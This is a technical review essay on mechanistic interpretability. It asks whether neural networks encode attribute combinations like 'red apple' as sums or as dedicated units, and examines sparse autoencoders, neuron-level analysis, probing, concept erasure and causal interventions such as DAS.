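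In their first experiment, the two active features always had the same strength. The SAEs mostly learned directions for combinations. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one learned a direction for even a single original feature. A commenter calculated the same penalties as in the table, 2 against √2. The commenter argued, and Anders agreed, that the combinations were the true features of this dataset, since no feature ever varied without its partner.

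The second experiment is harder to dismiss because the two strengths varied independently. The SAEs found the combinations even more consistently, which surprised Anders and colleagues, but the penalty can explain this result too. Suppose "red" has strength x and "apple" has strength y, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With attribute entries, the total activation is x + y, which averages 1. If x is larger than y, the combination dictionary can reconstruct the same vector exactly by activating "red apple" at (x + y)/√2 and "red pear" at (x − y)/√2. This total, √2 times the larger strength, averages about 0.94. The combination dictionary therefore has a slightly lower penalty on average, even though it represents a bright red apple partly as a pear.

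Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 50% or 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. More SAEs then found the original features, but many still didn't. The penalty can't fully explain these failures, because if the attributes are still at right angles, a four-entry attribute dictionary has a lower average penalty than a combination dictionary once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. At 75%, the averages are 0.63 for the attribute dictionary and 0.77 for the combination dictionary. The SAEs probably got stuck in poor solutions during training, as another commenter suspected. Anders and colleagues found that this happened less often in preliminary experiments with larger dictionaries and more features, so a network with two coordinates may exaggerate the problem.

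### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces one broad entry with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. An entry for "apple" could similarly split into "red apple" and "green apple". The split by itself doesn't show that the network represents the two kinds of apple as separate units, because a larger SAE can lower the sparsity penalty by giving one entry to a combination that the network represents as a sum of attributes.

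In feature absorption, the dictionary still has a general entry, but that entry doesn't respond in some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has entries for "red", "apple" and "red apple". SAEs are trained to use few entries at once, so the SAE may describe a red apple with the third entry alone, and the "apple" entry may respond only to apples of other colours. In the earlier set of 1,000 photographs, which contained 450 red apples and 50 green ones, an "apple" entry with this gap would miss 90% of the apples. Someone who looked only at its strongest activations would see apples and might not notice the gap. Some newer SAEs must also reconstruct the vectors using only the first part of the dictionary. This reduces absorption, because the general entries have to work without the specific ones.

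### Are dictionary entries the basic units?

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They compared eight SAEs for one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and two SAEs for Gemma 2.

Inserting entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. If an entry adds new information, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller SAE already covers the same information, the reconstruction gets worse, because that information is now added twice. Entries whose direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 entries in the larger SAE, 657 met this criterion, so the smaller SAE, which had 768 entries, was incomplete. One of the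 657 responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no counterpart in the smaller SAE.

Other entries in the larger SAEs closely resembled several entries in a smaller one, as a "blue square" entry would resemble both "blue" and "square". To see whether such entries break down into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which reconstructs another SAE's dictionary directions instead of a network's representations. It described 49,152 directions using 2,304 meta-entries, with about four for each direction. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

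As a check on these descriptions, GPT-4o-mini was shown the parts of an entry and had to pick the entry from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the other four candidates were random entries, so a rough description was often enough. The parts listed for Einstein would also fit other German scientists, so whatever distinguishes him from them must lie in the rest of the direction. On average, the meta-SAE left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. This may be partly an interaction remainder and partly ordinary parts that the small meta-dictionary lacks.

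The meta-entries also resembled the entries of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Many entries in large dictionaries are therefore roughly sums of entries in smaller ones, as the toy calculation predicts. But a meta-SAE also has to use few entries at a time, so its entries may be combinations too. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

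### One feature that looks like several

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warn in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that relations between objects can also mislead dictionary methods. Suppose a network multiplies "red" by a label for the first or second object, as in the tensor-product codes above. If the labels are at right angles, so are the two products, and an SAE will list "red as first object" and "red as second object" as unrelated entries. This hides the fact that the network builds both from one vector for "red" and one rule.

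Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* proposes a more general reason for the shortcomings of SAEs: networks encode the identity of features and their integration in two complementary codes that share the same neurons. An ordinary SAE must either give an interaction its own dictionary entry or leave it in the reconstruction error. A missing "red apple" entry is therefore weak evidence that the network has no interaction remainder. In the toy code with the product term, a dictionary with only attribute entries still captures 89% of the variation, and the product term is in the part it misses.

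### Can a feature be split into independent parts?

Some features may need more than one direction. A cluster of GPT-2's SAE entries, for instance, reproduces the days of the week as a circle. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when such a feature counts as a single unit. They call it reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can divide them into two parts, a and b, that satisfy either of these conditions:

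- Independence: p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b), so knowing one part says nothing about the other.
- Mixture: for some share of the data, b is constant and only a varies.

Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the test measures how close the data come. A smooth circle satisfies neither condition, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position, and no straight line contains a large share of the points.

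If all four combinations are equally common, the additive toy code splits into independent colour and fruit coordinates, but the toy code with the product term doesn't. To split into independent parts, its four points would have to form a rectangle or lie on a line, but they are the corners of a tetrahedron. The independence condition can therefore be used to detect an interaction remainder on fully crossed data.

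The test can't distinguish combinations from attributes on correlated data. Colour and fruit are strongly dependent among the 1,000 photographs, so even a purely additive code fails the independence condition. The mixture condition adds another problem, because the red apples and green pears make up 94% of the photographs and lie on one line, which the test could split off as a feature. This "red apple versus green pear" feature would reflect how often the combinations occur rather than how the network encodes them.

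In a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers argue that whether features behave linearly matters more than whether they are one-dimensional, since most methods could adapt to multidimensional features. Similarly, if a network represented a red apple as a point on a circle of hues plus a separate vector for "apple", the code would still be additive.

### What a neuron can compute

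Neurons can be studied without training a separate dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each neuron in a transformer's MLP layers computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the token's representation. If a neuron responds only to red apples, the network itself has computed the combination, so the neuron is better evidence of the combination than a dictionary entry would be.

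A single neuron can easily do this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model whose neurons multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through a smooth function called SiLU, x/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose the sum that goes through SiLU is 1 for red and −1 for green, and the other is 1 for apples and −1 for pears. The neuron's activations are then:

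| | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Green | −0.27 | 0.27 |

These numbers are half the product of colour and fruit, plus 0.23 times the fruit value, so one neuron is enough to add the toy code's product term. The neuron responds positively to red apples and negatively to red pears, so researchers often interpret the two signs of such a neuron separately.

### Unrelated concepts in one neuron

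Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because one neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that most such mixtures aren't arbitrary. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes, and also responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face. Other neurons start responding to related things as well during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

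In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Both the tools and the standard for a successful interpretation may have changed since 2023.

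In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

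They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This looks more like Olah's composition than superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's entries, which removes one of the main reasons for training an SAE.

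### Neurons for meaningful combinations

None of these results show whether neurons represent attributes or combinations, because a neuron for "red" and a neuron for "red apple" would each respond mainly to one concept. The results are evidence against neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, such as red apples and tax law, but not against neurons for any combination that makes sense as a single concept.

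Some of the neurons in Cammarata's essay look like combinations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the example of a neuron for feeling righteous when a bargain turns out better than the expensive alternative, and compares neurons to German compound words. Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, but it happens in the network itself, so an SAE penalty can't be the cause. It suggests that larger networks make finer distinctions. But a specific kind of car may be only a narrower value of one attribute. A neuron that responds to red cars but not to red vans or blue cars would be clearer evidence of a combination.

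A neuron can also look more specific than it is. If its activation is just the sum of the colour and fruit values, like the score of the additive "red apple" probe earlier, all its strongest activations still come from red apples. To avoid being misled, a researcher can record the neuron's average activation for all four combinations and compute

r(red apple) − r(green apple) − r(red pear) + r(green pear)

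This is 0 for the additive neuron and 2 for the SiLU neuron above. Neuroscientists use the same comparison to detect nonlinear mixed selectivity.

Weak activations may matter little in practice, though. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers (groups of neurons that handle only some tokens), its loss rose by 2.9%. If later layers mostly depend on strong activations, even an additive neuron may effectively detect red apples. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons, and a model that read a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But "responds to red things" might pass this test for a red apple neuron, because random text rarely mentions anything red. A harder test would be to tell passages about red apples from passages about red pears and green apples.

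Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-authored the study by Leask and colleagues, thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He is also concerned that a neuron with a clear meaning of its own could play a different role when it fires together with another, Hindustan Times reports. In an additive code, "red apple" exists only as the joint activity of "red" neurons and "apple" neurons, so even a complete and accurate list of what each neuron means would not include it.

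## Whether a model uses the combination that a probe finds

A probe can find "red apple" in a layer even if no later part of the network reads it from there. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that a network represents from information that its later computations use. It cites earlier work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require. To find out whether a model uses a combination, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

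### From decodable to used

Suppose a model sorts red apples, and nothing else, into a special bin. Getting from a successful probe to the claim that the model uses a representation of the combination for this takes five premises:

1. A probe can read "red apple" from a layer's vectors for new pictures.
2. The vectors contain something specific to the combination, and not just the two attributes.
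3. This something is in a format that later layers can read.
4. Later layers do read it.
5. What they read affects the sorting.

A test for XOR can support premise 2. A linear probe also supports premise 3, because researchers treat a simple decoder as a stand-in for the next layer or brain area (*Use and usability*, 2026). But probes provide no evidence for premises 4 or 5.

These premises can fail in practice. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers fine-tuned to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens that showed the objects, but replacing those tokens with ones from another picture had no effect on the answer. If these models took their answer from the summary token, as such models usually do, nothing after the final layer could use the other tokens. In the middle layers, the object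 tokens strongly influenced the answer, although probes read the count from them poorly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes could read many task variables from networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but that deleting the probes' directions did little damage, or about as much as deleting random directions.

A direction can also affect a model's behaviour without being easy to decode. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the strongest effect on behaviour distinguished two tasks only 54% of the time, compared with 82.5% for random directions. That direction may carry something other than which task the model is doing, so a failed probe for one property doesn't show that the model doesn't use the direction.

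### Changing one part at a time

Any vector for a fruit can be split into an overall average, a colour part, an object part and an interaction remainder, as in the calculation of R² earlier. A factorial intervention changes these parts separately. Starting from a red apple, a researcher can make three edits:

- Colour edit: replace the colour part for "red" with the one for "green".
- Object edit: replace the object part for "apple" with the one for "pear".
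- Remainder edit: replace the red apple's remainder with the green apple's.

In the toy code with the product term, the researcher flips the sign of one coordinate of the red apple's vector, (1, 1, 0.5), to get (−1, 1, 0.5), (1, −1, 0.5) or (1, 1, −0.5). They then run the rest of the network on the edited vector and record the network's score for the special bin. The table scales this score so that a real red apple gets 1 and a real green apple or red pear gets 0. Its values are based on the assumption that the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates.

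| Code | Colour edit | Object edit | Remainder edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0 | 1 (nothing to change) |
| Additive plus product term, which later layers ignore | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive plus product term, which later layers use to compute AND | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dedicated, two colours and two kinds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dedicated, 10 colours and 20 kinds | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The remainder edit settles whether the model uses anything specific to the combination. In the first two rows, the model does not. Later layers add up the evidence for "red" and "apple", as a probe would, and the model treats red apples specially as a result. In the last row, that special treatment depends almost entirely on the remainder.

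A multiplicative code with linearly independent attribute vectors gives the same results as a dedicated code. Researchers could tell them apart by inserting a remainder predicted from other fruit, which should work only if the network combines attributes by a rule. If the network instead keeps "red" and "apple" at separate tokens and links them with a binding signal, there is no remainder to edit. In that case, swapping the binding signals of "red" and "green" should make the model treat the apple as green.

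The score has to be graded. If the model put everything above 0.4 in the special bin, no single edit in the third row would change the outcome, and the researcher might conclude that the model uses none of the parts. It also helps to check other behaviour, since the model should still be able to name the colour and the fruit after a clean remainder edit. The experiment that subtracted attribute vectors from CLIP's embeddings made a similar edit, but it measured the accuracy of new probes rather than CLIP's behaviour.

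### A combination that the output doesn't read

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) changed one factor at a time in small transformers trained on arithmetic. The input is a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the network has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. An obvious first step is to compute N/B^D, which combines all three inputs. Linear probes predicted this quantity from the vector for the D token with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.50 for a linear prediction from the raw inputs.

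Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from the D token with what they would have read in a different problem. If the answer positions relied on N/B^D from this token, the answer should have changed no matter which input differed between the two problems.

| What differed in the other problem | Answers that stayed the same (%) | Answers that matched the other problem (%) |
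|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 99.84 |

So the answer positions read only D from a vector in which a probe can find the combination. This may be partly because training didn't produce the combination, since probes could already read it fairly well from untrained networks. The network has to combine N, B and D somewhere, and Darade and Thorat suggest that it does so at the answer positions, which they didn't analyse in detail.

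### Deleting an attribute

Earlier experiments mostly deleted information instead of swapping it. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers remove a property from the representation and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. The 2021 study used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the property, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats.

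Lovering and Pavlick used INLP in 2022 to test networks against criteria for concepts that Fodor had set out in 1998. Their pictures belonged to 18 classes with made-up names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either clean or fuzzy edges. They tested five image networks, three pretrained and two trained from scratch, in four ways:

- Grounding: if only the shape in a picture changes, the predicted class should change to match. The networks were right about 98% of the time. When 99% of each class had the same colour in training, pretrained networks were still right about 75% of the time on pictures without this correlation, where chance is 5.6%.
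- Types: a probe for "vertical" should also work in new combinations. It did, with the drop in accuracy described earlier when the probe had seen only one context.
- Modularity: after the layout is deleted, probes should still detect the shape and the edges. The networks largely passed.
- Causality: after the layout is deleted, the predicted class should have the right layout only by chance, or 33% of the time. All five networks failed, with accuracy staying far above that. More rounds of INLP damaged the other attributes too.

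Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent each combination as its own symbol, alongside its parts, and that the class predictions rely on the combinations. The toy code with the product term behaves this way. Deleting its colour coordinate makes linear probes for colour fail, as subtracting the attribute vectors did for CLIP. But a classifier for the four combinations can still tell a red apple, now at (0, 1, 0.5), from a green one, now at (0, 1, −0.5).

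The same failure could also have happened because the main results used only the first round of INLP, which may have left some layout information behind. The class predictions came from a linear classifier that Lovering and Pavlick had trained on each network's output, so the causality test compares two readouts of the same vector and doesn't show what the network uses. They also checked whether the networks compose the parts from layer to layer. Parts became readable before classes, but before the final layer, mistakes about classes mostly didn't match mistakes about parts.

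There are now better deletion methods than INLP. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares INLP with two of them, mean projection, which deletes the difference between class averages, and LEACE, which removes linearly readable information with less distortion. Both passed control tests, unlike INLP. But they wouldn't necessarily change the result of the causality test. In the toy example, the combinations are still readable even though no linear information about colour is left.

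Nonlinear methods can remove more, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that no method can delete a concept completely and keep everything else if the information worth keeping reveals that concept. "Red apple" implies "red", so a method that fully deletes colour must also delete the combination.

### What else a deletion removes

Deletion is even harder to interpret when attributes are correlated. Most of the 1,000 photographs in the earlier set show red apples or green pears. In the additive toy code, the average red vector minus the average green vector is therefore about (2, 1.77, 0), which reflects the difference in fruit nearly as much as the difference in colour. Deleting this direction shrinks the distance between a red apple and a green pear from 2.83 to 0.17. If the model then stops sorting red apples correctly, the cause could be the loss of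 "red", of "apple" or of both.

*MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) limits such damage by allowing only edits in directions along which natural representations vary. That wouldn't help with the photographs, because the difference between red apples and green pears is one of those directions. Fully crossed data, which would also include green apples and red pears, would help.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores edits on completeness (how thoroughly they change the target property) and selectivity (how little they change anything else). It combines the two with a harmonic mean, so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity. Edits that do better on one measure usually do worse on the other. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that more powerful edits may also cause more unintended changes, and a change in behaviour could then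 be due to either the intended change or the unintended ones.

### Separate weights for separate parts

In 2023, Lepori and colleagues looked in a network's weights for the parts of a combined task. The network saw four pictures, each with two shapes. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to find the odd one out.

They froze the trained network and searched for a small set of weights that could detect "inside" on its own. If the network has a separate part for "inside", these weights should do better when the odd one out breaks the "inside" rule than when it breaks the "touching" rule. With those weights removed, the full network should show the opposite pattern. Other tasks used the number of shapes or grammatical agreement between words. The networks were two types of convolutional network and a small BERT model, with three copies per task.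 Vision transformers didn't learn the picture tasks well enough to be included.

The isolated weights did better on their own part of the task in all 16 combinations of network, task and part. The removal test found a statistically significant difference in only 8 of the 16. For the "inside and touching" task, the results for ResNet50, one of the convolutional networks, were no different from those for networks with random weights. The comparison with random weights is needed because choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, and can produce an "inside" detector that the network never had. Lepori and colleagues also chose the search settings that gave the clearest separation on validation data, which may have made the results look better.

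The study is fairly good evidence that some networks compute parts of a task separately. It doesn't rule out a representation of the combination in a later layer, where the parts come together.

### Swapping colour and shape

Newer work often copies activations from one input to another, a method called interchange intervention or activation patching. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activations to copy. It adjusts a set of directions until copying the values along them makes the model give the answer that a change in the chosen attribute should produce.

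Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, used DAS on vision transformers that judged whether two objects had the same colour and shape, with 16 possible colours and 16 possible shapes. In the early layers of a CLIP model, they could replace either an object's colour or its shape without disturbing the other, and the model's judgement changed accordingly. The model therefore uses colour and shape as separate parts. The experiment doesn't show that the code is purely additive, because these swaps could still work if a small remainder specific to the combination also affected the judgement.

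From layer 5 onwards, such swaps did no better than chance. A harder task required the model to compare two pairs of objects. A probe could read whether a pair matched from about layer 5 to the end, but adding the probe's direction reliably changed the model's answer only at layer 5. The model had presumably moved the information elsewhere by the later layers.

Models whose colours and shapes were easier to swap also did better on new combinations. To test whether separating colour from shape causes this, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues trained models from scratch with an extra loss that pushed the two into different halves of the vector. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 76.0% to 86.1%, but accuracy on the ordinary test set rose more, from 76.5% to 94.6%. The extra loss made the task easier to learn overall, so it isn't clear that separation helps with new combinations in particular.

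### Vectors that the network never produces

An edit can give the network a vector unlike any it computes by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found this with three common methods, including DAS. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate units that no natural input activates.

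The factorial intervention is open to this problem. The colour edit produces (−1, 1, 0.5), but a real green apple is at (−1, 1, −0.5). Suppose a later unit computes

max(0, −colour + fruit + 2·third − 2)

where "third" is the third coordinate. Its output is 0 for all four real fruits and 1 for the edited vector. If this unit affects the sorting, the edit reveals something about the unit but nothing about how the network sorts real fruit.

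Experiments on the four real vectors alone can't show whether later layers read the third coordinate or work out the combination from the other two, because colour and fruit completely determine the third coordinate in those vectors. As a compromise, a researcher can make small edits. If the third coordinate naturally varies between 0.4 and 0.6 across pictures of red apples, the researcher can move it within that range. In the third row of the table above, moving it from 0.6 to 0.4 would lower the score by 0.1. Grant and colleagues instead add a penalty to DAS that keeps edited vectors close to natural ones. The penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the success rate, but they stress that this doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

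### Dormant pathways

Even a swap that works perfectly can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal.

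Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and swap in the value from x = 3, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2·1 + 1 = 3. The swap succeeds even though the unit that carries the signal does not change, because it uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to choose between two names. Replacing all the activations in one MLP layer moved the model's preference by −8%, slightly the wrong way, but replacing only their component along one direction learned with DAS moved it by 46.7%. Removing the part of that direction that can't affect the output reduced the effect to 13.5%. Whether this counts as an illusion is disputed, since two real effects within a layer could also cancel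 out.

A useful check is to compare the effect of swapping a learned direction with that of swapping the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of swapping all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In one small language model, swapping a direction learned with the usual DAS loss moved the answer about three times as far as swapping the whole vector. Across 14 models, training DAS to match the natural effect instead of maximising it brought the results close to those of whole-vector swaps. If a "red apple" direction has a very large effect, this may therefore be due more to how DAS was trained than to the network.

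Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models to measure how readily DAS finds them. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. On a task about gendered pronouns, when the pathways were of a kind that visibly activates unusual units, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on them. The distance between edited and natural vectors did not help identify these cases. Restricting later neurons to their natural range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked better, but this often missed pathways whose individual neurons stayed within that range.

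In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the same check flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. An experiment on the interaction remainder is restricted in a similar way, because it excludes the colour and object parts by design. The check is therefore more important there than for an ordinary swap.
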